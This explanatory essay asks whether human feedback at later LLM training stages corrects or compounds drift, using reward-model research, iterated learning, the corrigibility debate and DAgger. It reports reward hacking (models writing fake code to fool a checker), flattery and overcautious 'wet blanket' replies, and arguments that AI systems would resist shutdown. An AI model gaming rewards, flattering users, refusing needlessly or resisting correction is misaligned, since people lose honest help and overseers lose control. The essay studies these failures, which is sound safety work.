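# Does fresh human feedback at later training stages correct earlier drift or compound it?

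## Training stages, drift, and where people can step in

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word fragment. Developers train it in stages. Pretraining teaches it to continue text of every kind, and later stages, together called post-training, turn it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Several developers have published a description of how their assistant should behave. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, calls its own a constitution. The guidelines that developers give to the people who rate answers are less public. Any such written statement of intended behaviour can serve as a source text for checking what the model does.

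Drift is an unintended change in a model's behaviour, caused by a training stage, that moves it away from its source text. At most stages developers also collect fresh human feedback in the form of labels, expert reviews, user ratings or reports of misbehaviour. Whether that feedback removes earlier drift or adds to it depends partly on where in the process people step in and what happens to their feedback afterwards.

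### The stages in order

In pretraining, the model learns from a very large collection of web pages and other text. People influence this stage only by choosing and filtering the text. The resulting base model has wide knowledge but does not consistently respond to a question by answering it.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect example answers and train the model to imitate them. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT recipe, which Lambert's post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats as the foundation of the field, used about 10,000 examples, most of them written by people. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, most written by other language models.

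Preference data come next. They record which of two or more answers a judge preferred. A judge typically sees two answers to one prompt and marks a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". The answers usually come from the model in training or a closely related one because, as Lambert explains, judgements about unrelated models' answers make less effective training data. The judgements are purely relative, so the judge picks an answer even when both are wrong. Outside vendors often employ the judges and deliver the data in weekly batches, with the early weeks spent calibrating the instructions.

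Judges cannot read every answer the assistant writes during reinforcement learning, so developers first train a reward model on the preference data to score answers in their place. The assistant then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more probable. To discourage large changes, developers subtract a KL penalty from the score. The penalty grows as the assistant's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the assistant as it was when the stage began, and a setting called β controls the penalty's weight.

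The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates the quality it is meant to measure. Overoptimisation occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while that quality stalls or falls. Lambert reproduces an early test by Anthropic researchers, who split a set of preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained an assistant against one of the two reward models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer appeared on the other. This test can detect mistakes specific to one reward model, but not mistakes the judges share, because both halves of the data contain their choices.

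Before release, red-teamers try to make the model misbehave, and release tests combine fixed sets of prompts with expert review and sometimes small trials with real users. After release, users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, complain, or ask for another answer. The model's outputs then help train its successors. Anthropic reports that Claude writes conversations and answers, and ranks possible responses, to help train future versions.

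Current recipes repeat stages and branch much more than this outline suggests. According to *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026), Meta's Llama 3 went through six rounds of post-training, with the best models of one round seeding the next. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code now often relies on automatic checks of the answer, leaving people to choose the tasks. Several 2026 recipes train separate specialist models, then teach a single student model to match their output probabilities for each fragment of text. DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each used more than ten such teachers.

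### What human judgement does at each point

A person's judgement can supply a training signal, detect a fault, or block a release. These jobs fall at different points.

| Point in the pipeline | What people contribute | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Choice and filtering of text | Indirect training signal |
| SFT | Example answers, or prompts and filters for machine-written ones | Training signal |
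| Preference data | Choices between answers | Training signal |
| Reward model | Audits of its scores, where anyone makes them | Detection |
| Reinforcement learning | Choice of prompts, penalty and stopping point | Indirect training signal |
| Red-teaming | Prompts that provoke misbehaviour | Detection; training signal if developers train on them |
| Release tests | Expert opinion and the decision to ship | Detection and blocking |
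| User feedback | Ratings and complaints | Detection; training signal if developers train on them |
| Reuse of outputs | Selection of what the next model learns from | Indirect training signal |

The same thumbs-down can serve more than one of these purposes. On a monitoring chart, it helps engineers notice a fault. When used in a reward model, it changes the assistant, and a later fall in thumbs-down ratings is weaker evidence of improvement because training has targeted that number. Blocking leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. For example, in April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers while it developed stronger safeguards against misuse.

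### Drift and deliberate change

A model's behaviour can also differ from the source text because the text has changed. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of what its models do. A new rule therefore creates a gap even if no training stage has gone wrong. The company names other causes too: training cannot cover every situation, it can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, and a model can learn the right outputs for reasons that produce the wrong ones in new situations. The last two are drift, but a gap caused by a rule that models have not yet been trained on is not.

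A deliberate change has an author and a date, but the line between deliberate change and drift still needs watching. When OpenAI finds that training has taught a model something contrary to the Spec, it may change either the training or the Spec to make them agree. If it rewrites the Spec publicly, outsiders can at least examine the decision. The change is less visible when judges approve drifted behaviour as if someone had intended it, because the text stays the same while the new feedback preserves or strengthens the behaviour.

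A single compliance score cannot separate drift from the other gaps. *SpecEval* (2025) describes an automated test of 16 models with 2,360 prompts drawn from the published specifications of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Language models judged the answers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79% compliance. The missing 21 points could reflect drift, rules newer than the model, or errors by the automated judges. To show drift, an evaluator has to test the model before and after a training stage, using the same prompts and the same version of the specification.

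### An example: "say when you are unsure"

Suppose a source text contains the rule "say when you are unsure", and the model is unsure about 100 questions. Under the rule, it should hedge all 100 answers.

The people who write the SFT examples look up each fact first, so they are sure of their answers and hedge in only 60 of 100. The model cannot look anything up, but it learns their tone and, after SFT, also hedges in 60 of 100 answers. Raters then compare a hedged and an unhedged version of the same answer. They are in a hurry, cannot easily check the facts, and find the unhedged version slightly more competent, so they choose it in 55 of 100 pairs.

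A reward model that learned this lean exactly would score flat answers only a little higher. Reinforcement learning enlarges the lean anyway, because flat answers earn that small advantage on every question. In the standard theory, if the reward model's scores reproduce the raters' odds and training runs to its optimum, the model's odds of answering flatly are multiplied by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. With β at 0.2, odds of 55 to 45 are raised to the fifth power, giving a factor of about 2.7, and hedged answers fall from 60 in 100 to about 35. If the reward model exaggerates and scores as though the raters had chosen the flat version 65 times in 100, the factor is about 22 and only 6 hedged answers remain. If the developer then uses this model's answers as examples for the next model, that model starts from 6, even though nobody decided that the assistant should stop hedging.

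The numbers are invented, but the October 2025 Model Spec has a similar rule. In it, OpenAI (2025) ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, a confident wrong answer. A preference for confident answers therefore matches this ranking only when the answers are right, and raters who do not check the facts cannot tell whether they are. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists time pressure among the conditions that lead raters to rely on superficial features of an answer.

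*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) also offers evidence for the later steps of the story. It compared successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. The base and SFT versions produced more hedges than expressions of certainty, and the version after reinforcement learning did the opposite. In the preference data behind an open reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. This slight preference against hedging may be partly justified, since unsure answers are probably wrong more often. The reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86. These scores are consistent with the model exaggerating the preference in the data, but they can't be used to measure the exaggeration because the scores and percentages are on different scales. The findings fit the invented SFT step less well, because in these models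 the reversal came only with reinforcement learning.

Newer reward models have the same fault. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five in *One Bias After Another*, four of them at or near the state of the art. All five scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged wrong one more often than not, the reverse of OpenAI's order. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average. Reward models can also favour features that people mildly dislike. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), surface features such as flattery and vagueness had an average correlation of +0.36 with the choices of trained preference models and −0.12 with those of people.

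### The telephone view and the corrective view

On the telephone view, post-training works like the children's game in which each player whispers to the next what they think they heard. Reinforcement learning starts from whatever SFT produced. Raters judge the current model's own answers, so they can't choose a hedged answer if neither answer in a pair contains a hedge. The KL penalty then penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model that has already drifted, which makes the drift harder to reverse. When models write the examples and rank the responses used to train their successors, even the human part of the signal has passed through an earlier model. The raters also may not know what the source text was intended to mean, since they work from instructions that a vendor may have passed on.

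Research on forgetting supports this view. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, describe post-training as a long pipeline in which every round risks weakening what earlier rounds established. In one benchmark they survey, training aligned models on a sequence of new tasks weakened their instruction following and safety behaviour. The new tasks were not meant to restore those behaviours, so the result does not show what happens when people use later training to repair them.

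The corrective view holds that training differs from the game of telephone because people at later stages can still check the source text and can often ask its writers what they meant. Anthropic treats its constitution as the final authority on Claude's behaviour and uses it at various stages of training. A rater who has read the rule about uncertainty can apply it to the tenth model as well as to the first. Recognising a good answer is also easier than writing one, so people can correct a model whose answers they could not have produced. On this view, using the model's own answers helps because it directs raters' attention to the model's current faults, although the telephone view counts it as a weakness. Each further round then gives people another chance to catch an error while it is small.

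Some evidence also supports the corrective view. Hou and colleagues cite work in which part of the apparent forgetting was recoverable because the model had kept the underlying knowledge and lost only its alignment to the task. OpenAI reports that compliance with the Model Spec has risen across successive models, and attributes only a small part of the rise to measuring older models against newer rules. This trend is consistent with the corrective view, but it doesn't separate the effect of human feedback from other changes between models.

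Both sides can accept the same description of the pipeline, but they disagree about what people contribute at later stages. If raters know the source text, see the answers that violate it and judge by it, they add information that the model's outputs have lost. But more labels will reinforce the model's confident tone if raters have come to like it.

### Finding a fault and removing it

Even a judge who knows exactly what the rule meant can only identify the fault. To repair it, developers have to turn the judge's observation into training data or a changed reward, and the next update has to change the behaviour on prompts that nobody listed, preferably without disturbing anything else. Any of these steps can fail even if the diagnosis is perfect. Someone also has to act on the diagnosis. Before OpenAI released its overly flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, expert testers said that the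 model "felt off", as Lambert recounts, but the standard tests looked good and trial users preferred it.

Published release documents describe faults that had been detected but were still present at release. Anthropic reports that an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.1 found slightly more misaligned behaviour overall than in Claude Opus 5, including a somewhat greater readiness to cooperate with misuse. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found much less flattery than in its predecessor but a slight increase in "wet blanket" replies, which are needlessly discouraging or moralising. The remedy for flattery may have gone too far, though the two figures alone cannot establish this.

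The evidence for overshooting is firmer in reward models. Developers had long known that these models favoured long answers, and some curated their training data to remove the preference. Fein and colleagues found that several of the resulting reward models now penalise length so heavily that they score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The developer in the invented example could make the same mistake if, after learning that its model hedges only 6 times in 100, it told raters to reward every hedge. The count might return to 100, but the model would then also hedge on questions it can answer well, which OpenAI ranks below giving a plain correct answer.

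## When new judgement can undo earlier loss

Information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another, can measure how much information about the source text people at a later stage have that the model has lost. This amount is an upper limit on what their feedback could restore, and feedback may restore less in practice.

### How much a judge can add

Mutual information, written I(X; Y), is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. One bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Let S stand for the source text, M1 for a model trained on it, and M2 for a model trained only on the outputs of M1. Someone who had never read the source text could try to infer it from either model's behaviour. By the data-processing inequality,

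I(S; M2) ≤ I(S; M1).

M2 can't contain more information about the source text than M1 does, because everything M2 has from that text came through M1. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) applies the data processing inequality to models trained repeatedly on their predecessors' outputs. The paper uses "grounding" to mean corrective influence from outside the loop, such as retained evidence, experiments or formal verification.

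A human judgement J can play this part if the judge knows the source text by some other route. When the next model, M3, learns from both M2 and J, the limit becomes

I(S; M3) ≤ I(S; M2) + I(S; J | M2).

The last term is the conditional mutual information, the information J provides about the source text beyond what M2 provides. It is zero when the judge knows nothing about the text that can't be learned from the model. A rater who learned what a good answer sounds like by using the assistant for months is in that position, and even ten thousand such raters would provide no new information about the text.

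Suppose the source text answers 100 independent yes-or-no questions about conduct, and someone who hasn't read it would consider yes and no equally likely for each. The text then provides 100 bits of information. M1 gets 90 answers right. M2 copies M1 with the same 10% error rate and gets about 82 right, including about one where a copying error reverses M1's mistake. M1's behaviour provides about 53 of the 100 bits, and M2's about 32. A judge with the text open can supply the 68 bits missing from M2. A judge who works from memory and gets 80 right, with mistakes unrelated to M2's, adds about 17 bits despite being less accurate than M2.

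A developer can easily waste those 17 bits. The judge and the model disagree on about 31 questions, and training the model to follow the judge on all of them lowers its score from 82 to 80. But those questions include about 14 of the model's 18 mistakes, so a developer who checked just those questions against the source text could raise the score to about 96.

A model can also gain information about a rule without following it more closely. A judge who misread the rule and always chose the wrong answer would provide as much information about it as one who always chose the right answer, but training on the wrong choices would teach the model the reverse of the rule. A model can also contain a rule without following it. OpenAI's Model Spec is public, for example, so the pretraining data of later models may well include it. Feedback can then improve behaviour by bringing out what the model already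 learned, without adding information. The recoverable forgetting that Hou and colleagues describe is of this kind.

### Drift and correction, stage by stage

A simple equation can show how these possibilities play out over several stages. It is an invented illustration, and so are its numbers. Let x(t) be the amount of drift after stage t, in arbitrary units, with 0 for a model that follows the source text. Then

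x(t+1) = (1 − k) × x(t) + d,

where d is the new drift that each stage brings and k is the share of existing drift that feedback removes. That share depends on three things:

k = reach × uptake × (1 − c).

Reach is the share of drifted behaviour that the judges see, and uptake is the share of a recognised fault that the next training update removes. The shared error, c, is how far the judges' standard has moved in the same direction as the model, as a fraction of the model's drift. If the model has drifted by 4 units and c is 0.5, the judges' standard has moved by 2, so they object only to the other 2. If c is 1, they see nothing wrong and approve the drift. If c is above 1, they prefer answers that have drifted even further.

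If d is 1 and reach times uptake is 0.5, drift with fully independent judges goes from 0 to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and levels off at 2, where each round of feedback removes as much drift as each stage adds. In the other rows of the table, only the shared error changes.

| Shared error (c) | k | Drift after 3 stages | Drift after 10 stages | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 2.0 | Settles at 2 |
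| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.31 | 3.8 | Settles at 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.71 | 6.5 | Settles at 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.00 | 10.0 | Grows by 1 per stage |
| 1.2 | −0.1 | 3.31 | 15.9 | Grows faster and faster |

At c = 1, the recursion reproduces the telephone view, and drift builds up exactly as it would without human feedback, even though people give feedback at every stage. The corrective view requires c to be below 1, but that alone doesn't ensure much correction. At c = 0.8, drift settles at five times the level it reaches with independent judges, and it takes about 22 stages to come within a tenth of its final level.

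Early drift also looks similar whether judges share most or all of the model's error. After three stages, it is 2.71 with judges who share 80% of the error and 3.00 with judges who share all of it, a difference that an ordinary evaluation could easily miss. Someone planning a round of feedback would therefore learn more by testing the judges on answers whose correct rating is already known than by waiting for a trend.

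Because k is a product, one weak factor can cancel the benefit of two strong ones. A project with 90% reach, 90% uptake and a shared error of 0.9 has a k of 0.081. A project with only 30% reach and 30% uptake but independent judges has a slightly higher k of 0.09.

### Errors the judges bring with them

Shared error covers only what the judges have absorbed from the model. People also have biases of their own, such as a liking for confident speakers that they had long before they used an assistant. Let b be the distance between the judges' standard and the source text, whatever the model does. Even with c at 0, feedback then pulls the model towards b instead of 0:

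x(t+1) = x(t) − k × (x(t) − b) + d.

Drift settles at x = b + d/k, where the correction, k × (x − b), equals the new drift, d. With b at 4 and the other numbers as before, it settles at 6. Even with perfect reach and uptake, which would raise k to 1, drift would settle at 5. More feedback from the same judges only brings the model to their standard faster. A model that started exactly on the source text would get worse with their feedback, drifting to 3, then 4.5, then 5.25.

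Shared error also amplifies bias. As the model moves towards the judges' standard, shared error moves the standard further away, so a bias of b has the effect of b/(1 − c). At c = 0.5, a bias of 4 has the same effect as a bias of 8 would have without shared error.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, proved a closely related result for a statistical model that repeatedly generates data and retrains on whatever a verifier accepts. The verifier, which could be a person or a better model, has its own estimate of the truth and accepts data close enough to it. In linear regression, the simple setting they used for the proof, retraining pulls the model towards the verifier's estimate, and the model reaches it if the amount of accepted data keeps growing. A stricter verifier changes how fast the model gets there but not where it ends up. Without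 a verifier, retraining doesn't pull the model in any particular direction. Even with a perfect verifier and unlimited data, the model needs several rounds of retraining.

In their analysis, unlike in the simple recursion, a slightly biased verifier can improve the model at first, because rejecting bad data removes random error. Later, as the random error shrinks and the verifier's bias accumulates, progress stops or reverses, so early improvement is weak evidence that later rounds will help.

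Yi and colleagues also tested the idea on a generator of handwritten digits trained on only 500 real images. In each of 40 rounds, a verifier trained on 60,000 real images kept the most realistic tenth of the generator's output. The best generator scored 21.17 on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, compared with 17.56 for one trained directly on all 60,000 images. The verifier had added information from real images that the generator had never been trained on. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, the generator stopped improving early or began to get worse.

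### Behaviour that nobody samples

Drift also depends on whether the judges miss the same behaviour each time, which a single figure for reach doesn't show. Suppose they recognise 80% of drifted behaviour and each update removes 62.5% of what they recognise, so k is again 0.5. If they miss a different fifth of the model's behaviour each time, the recursion holds on average and drift settles at 2.

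Suppose the judges always miss the same fifth, perhaps because it is conversations in a language that none of them reads. Drift settles at 1.6 in the other four-fifths, but it rises by 1 at every stage in the missed fifth because nothing corrects it there. The average over all behaviour is about 3.3 after ten stages and 7.3 after thirty. A chart based on the judges' own prompts would show 1.6 both times.

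Reach falls in this second case. The judges look at 80% of behaviour, but after ten stages that part contains only 39% of the drift. The calculation assumes that training on one kind of prompt doesn't change behaviour on others. In real models the effects spread, sometimes helpfully, so the other 20% may drift less than calculated. But a developer who never checks that 20% can't know whether the effects there are helpful or harmful.

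### Why a chain of learners moves in one direction

So far d has been a steady push away from the source text, but errors could also be more random, as in the game of telephone. Research on iterated learning, in which each learner learns from the one before, explains why random errors often don't cancel out even partly, as we would expect them to.

Griffiths, Lewandowsky and Kalish (2013), in *The Effects of Cultural Transmission Are Modulated by the Amount of Information*, open with a probably untrue story from the First World War about a message passed by word of mouth along a trench. It began as "Send reinforcements. We are going to advance" and arrived as "Send three and sixpence. We are going to a dance". The final message is wrong, but it is still good English. If the story were true, each soldier would have turned what he half heard into something he might expect to hear.

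In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) worked out where such a chain ends up. Each learner hears utterances from the previous one, infers which language produced them, and speaks that language to the next. The learner combines this evidence with a prior, which is how readily the learner would adopt each language before hearing anything. If learners choose among languages in proportion to the resulting probabilities, the chance of finding a given language far along the chain equals its prior probability. The first speaker's language no longer matters by then, because it entered the chain only once and the prior acted on every learner.

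In their example, two languages agree about half of the objects people mention. Each learner hears one utterance, speakers make mistakes 5% of the time, and the learners' prior favours language A over language B by 60 to 40. By their formulas, a chain that starts in B has a 56% chance of being in A three learners later, and a chain that starts in A has a 63% chance. Both probabilities approach 60% as the chain continues. With an even prior and the same error rate, both would approach 50%. So the errors gradually remove the effect of the starting language, and the long-run probabilities depend on the learners' prior.

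Learners who always pick the most probable language, instead of choosing each language in proportion to its probability, can amplify a small initial preference. With the same settings, language A's long-run share is about 95%, although the prior gives it 60%. Reinforcement learning similarly amplified the raters' preference in the earlier hedging example.

Passing on more data at each step slows the process but doesn't change where it ends. Griffiths, Lewandowsky and Kalish derived the rate for learners who each estimate a single number from their predecessor's examples. If one example carries as much weight as the prior, the original value keeps half its influence at each step and about 0.1% after ten steps. With 40 examples per step, it keeps about 78% after ten steps.

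They also tested this on chains of people. The first person in each chain learned from examples that one quantity falls as another rises, and each later person learned from the previous person's answers. Earlier experiments had found that people expect two quantities to rise together. With four training examples per person, all five chains switched to the expected pattern within ten generations. With 40 training trials per person, only four of ten chains switched within eleven generations. The answers often changed abruptly from one rule to its opposite, so a drifting chain can look orderly throughout.

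Language models trained on one another's text show a similar pull. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) took two small open models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, through ten generations. Each generation began from the same base model and trained on passages written by the previous generation. They measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar grammatical structure. Chains that started from ordinary text and from artificially regular text ended with similar scores. Starting from ordinary text, the score peaked at 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Starting from artificially regular text, it rose from 0.52 to 0.54, then fell to 0.33.

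Guo and colleagues then tried filtering the passages between generations. Keeping a random 70% did not preserve the structure, but keeping the 70% that a separate model scored highest did. The model scored passages on tasks such as whether a reader could recover facts from them. Selection helped only when it reflected how well the writing worked. The experiment concerns grammar and a model did the scoring, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't show how well human raters would do.

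In iterated learning, the new drift, d, tends to point towards whatever the model learns most easily, so adding more stages won't average it away. But d should shrink as the model gets close to that point, so the recursion's steady growth at c = 1 can't go on for ever. Suppose the model's own tendencies pull it, at each stage, a tenth of the way towards a point 10 units from the source text. With no effective correction, total drift grows by 1 in the first stage, as before, but eventually levels off at 10. Independent judges with a k of 0.5 would hold it at about 1.7.

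These results assume that every learner has the same prior. When priors differ, the chain need not settle on a sensible average of them. Successive models from one developer are trained on much the same text, so they probably fit this assumption better than a chain of people with different backgrounds.

How knowledge is passed on also matters. In *Iterated Learning and the Cultural Ratchet*, Beppu and Griffiths (2009) found, through mathematical analysis and experiments with people, that knowledge did not accumulate when learners only observed earlier learners' behaviour. It could accumulate when learners told their successors how plausible the different hypotheses were. For model training, this favours giving raters the written rule and its reasons as well as examples of approved answers.

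### Christiano's basin and Yudkowsky's objection

Writers on AI risk have long debated whether repeated correction brings a system closer to what people want. They are mainly concerned with systems far more capable than today's assistants, but their positions depend on the same quantities.

Paul Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) makes the best-known case for optimism. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls a system corrigible if it helps people find and fix their mistakes in building it, keeps them informed about what it is doing, and leaves them in control. He argues that such a system does not need a perfect understanding of what its overseer wants, because even a rough understanding includes the overseer's wish for a better one. The system would therefore help correct itself, and would build successors that do the same. He calls the region in which this works a broad "basin of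 attraction". Developing AI there would be like walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a false step leads back to the path.

In the recursion, a cooperative system raises reach by reporting faults that the judges would have missed, and it raises uptake by not resisting repair. Christiano expects correction to continue unless drift becomes large enough to destroy corrigibility itself, which marks the edge of the basin. Suppose that edge is at 5 units of drift. With independent and unbiased judges, drift settles at 2, inside the basin. If c is 0.8, the system crosses the edge at the seventh stage. If c is 0 but the judges have a bias of 4, it crosses at the third. Both of the systems that crossed began exactly on target. A system that starts close to the target therefore stays in the basin only if c and b are low enough for drift to settle there and no single stage adds enough new drift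 to push it past the edge.

Christiano partly agrees, granting that some small changes to a system would move it out of the basin and that corrigibility learned from examples could fail in unfamiliar situations. He calls the argument informal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that human raters make predictable errors. A model that learns to predict their ratings accurately must learn those errors too, and a model that maximises the ratings will favour the cases where people misjudge most. More feedback would then make the model better at predicting the raters' judgements, including their mistakes.

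This objection doesn't depend on shared error, because raters with no prior exposure to the model (c = 0) would still bring their own bias, b. If b is above zero, feedback from the same people eventually stops helping. Yudkowsky draws the stronger conclusion that perfectly maximising human ratings would be fatal, which requires b to grow as the system gets better at finding answers that exploit the raters' mistakes.

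Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) show how such growth can happen in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained small language models on arithmetic, using an automatic checker with planted errors. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly affected the final result. The same was true when the checker rejected correct answers written in a certain format, because the models learned to avoid that format. Accepting wrong answers did lasting harm. When the checker accepted near misses, the models improved for a while and then stalled; by about step 50, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer they gave. When it accepted anything containing the word "python", the models learned to write fake code with made-up results, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

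Egashira and colleagues found that the checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict the outcome. Training could collapse completely even when the checker at first accepted very few wrong answers. Similarly, a bias measured on today's answers can understate the bias that training later exposes. The experiment doesn't show that human bias grows without limit, because the checker applied its planted rule mechanically, whereas a person who sees the word "python" in every sum may notice that something is wrong.

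Yudkowsky has another reason for expecting b to persist. A model with a false belief makes wrong predictions, and training can use those errors to correct the belief. He sees no equivalent check on a system whose values fit the training cases but go wrong elsewhere. How far this applies depends on the rule. For "say when you are unsure", a developer can look up whether the answers were right, measure how much the raters overvalue confidence, and correct for it. For a rule against flattery, there are no recorded right answers to look up, so a developer usually has to check one person's judgement against another's.

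Christiano in effect replies that b is small where it matters most. He thinks a system can easily predict that people want the off switch to work and don't want to be lied to. He also thinks recognising that a described plan would mislead someone is easier than inventing such a plan, and he expects these predictions to improve as systems become more capable. If he is right, judges can be biased about style and much else as long as they reliably judge whether the system is open to correction. Yudkowsky disputes that this openness would last. He argues that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off, and that a fault developers have fixed may return when the system is more intelligent. The k measured on today's models would then be a poor guide to later ones.

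Jeremy Gillen, in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, objects that developers can correct only the faults they can detect. He imagines engineers who must build a cargo ship for ocean storms but can test it only on a lake. They soon fix the leaks and the poor handling. After that they can learn little more from the lake, and the remaining danger lies in how the ocean differs from it. He expects AI developers to fix the detectable faults quickly and then run out of evidence in the same way. Adding training examples against a bad behaviour may remove the behaviour without removing its cause, and the developers then lose the sign that anything was wrong.

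Gillen concludes that this route to advanced AI is almost certain to fail. He bases this estimate on imagining designs that would pass every test and later misbehave, and he acknowledges that this is hard to do without bias. His narrower point doesn't depend on a forecast about advanced AI. In the example of the missing fifth, drift on the judges' own prompts is within 1% of its resting level after five stages. More rounds on those prompts achieve almost nothing, while drift elsewhere keeps growing until someone changes what the judges see.

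## Collecting feedback where the drift is

Choosing what the judges see is a sampling problem. Researchers in imitation learning, where a program learns a task by copying an expert, worked out a precise version of this problem more than a decade before ChatGPT. They found that an expert's advice can help much more when it covers the situations the learner gets into, not only those the expert would get into.

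### DAgger: expert labels where the learner goes

Suppose a program learns to steer by copying recordings of a good driver. The recordings mostly show the middle of the road, because good drivers stay there. If a small error takes the program near the edge, it has few examples to follow and will probably err again. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from a bound on this damage. If the program errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average in a task of T steps, because the first mistake can come at any step and every later step may go wrong too. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the bound is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors didn't compound.

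Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a first policy (a rule for choosing actions) to copy the recordings.
2. Let the current policy do the task, and record every situation it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, and train a new policy on the whole collection.
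5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that performs best in validation.

In an optional variant, the expert also takes control some of the time in early rounds, because a poor first policy gets stuck in places a better one would never visit.

With DAgger, the extra cost is at most uTε plus a constant. T is the length of the task, ε is the error rate of the best single policy on the situations collected, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. Doubling the length of the task doubles this bound but quadruples the bound for plain copying.

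Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game in which the track floats in space and the kart can fall off. Extra laps by the human expert did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly identical and none showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a Super Mario game, a program trained to copy an expert often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert, itself a planning program, always jumped from a distance and so never showed how to get free.

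The guarantee requires an expert who can name the right action in any situation, including ones the expert would never get into. Mistakes must also be recoverable, because if one wrong action can ruin the whole task, u is as large as T and the advantage disappears. The proof also assumes a "strongly convex" training loss, which has a single well-defined minimum, but large neural networks don't have such a loss.

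Later theory has made the gap between the two methods look smaller. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that plain copying can also keep error growth linear. Their result assumes the logarithmic loss standard for language models, an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, and a learner that uses the same parameters at every step and can represent the expert exactly. Without further assumptions, questioning the expert interactively can't improve on this. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, examined learners that can't represent the expert exactly. Such a learner's error can exceed that of the best model available to it by a factor that grows with the length of the text. The same limit applies to the training objectives used in interactive methods, so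 collecting labels on the learner's own mistakes doesn't fix a model that is too limited to copy the expert.

The practical case for the method therefore depends more on experiments. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained small "student" language models to fix software bugs, using a larger "teacher" model to supply the right next action at each point the student reached. Their 8-billion-parameter student solved 29.8% of the problems in a standard test, 3.6 percentage points more than the best alternative they tried. That alternative also collected labels on the student's own attempts, and both methods did better than copying the teacher's finished work. The result bears on where to collect labels, but the teacher was always a model, so it leaves open how well people would supply them.

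DAgger's expert names the right action, whereas a judge providing preference data can only choose between answers the model has already written. DAgger also assumes that its expert is always right. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) challenges this assumption, arguing that teachers make mistakes and that people or models can't always judge one step of a long task by itself. In the previous section's recursion, collecting feedback where the drift is increases reach but doesn't change the judges' bias or shared error.

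T also counts steps within a task, not training stages. When a user asks a single question, the model's earlier answers don't affect what it has to answer next. The analogy is closest for long conversations and for agents that work over many turns. For these, *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) proposes letting the student begin and having the expert take over at a random turn. A developer could do the same with people by having reviewers complete half-finished conversations, although this variant lacks DAgger's full guarantee.

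### Fresh comparisons on the latest model

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic adopted a similar routine for chat assistants in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Their reward model had become less reliable at high scores, and they suspected that it had been trained on too few answers of that quality. They had raters compare answers from their latest assistant, mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new assistant. They repeated this roughly every week for about five weeks and collected 22,000 comparisons.

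To check that the gain didn't come just from having more data, they trained two assistants on equal-sized sets of about 44,000 comparisons. One set came entirely from an early model. The other was an even mixture of comparisons from the early model, the best of several sampled answers, and the newer assistants. Raters clearly preferred the assistant trained on the mixture. This is good evidence that the origin of the answers matters, but the raters' preferences were the measure of success, so answers that appealed to a bias they shared would also have counted as progress.

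New comparisons were also harder to learn from. The final reward model predicted raters' choices on 74% of pairs from the early model and 67% of pairs from the newest models. Reinforcement learning narrows the range of answers a model gives, so Bai and colleagues often served several versions at once to keep the data varied.

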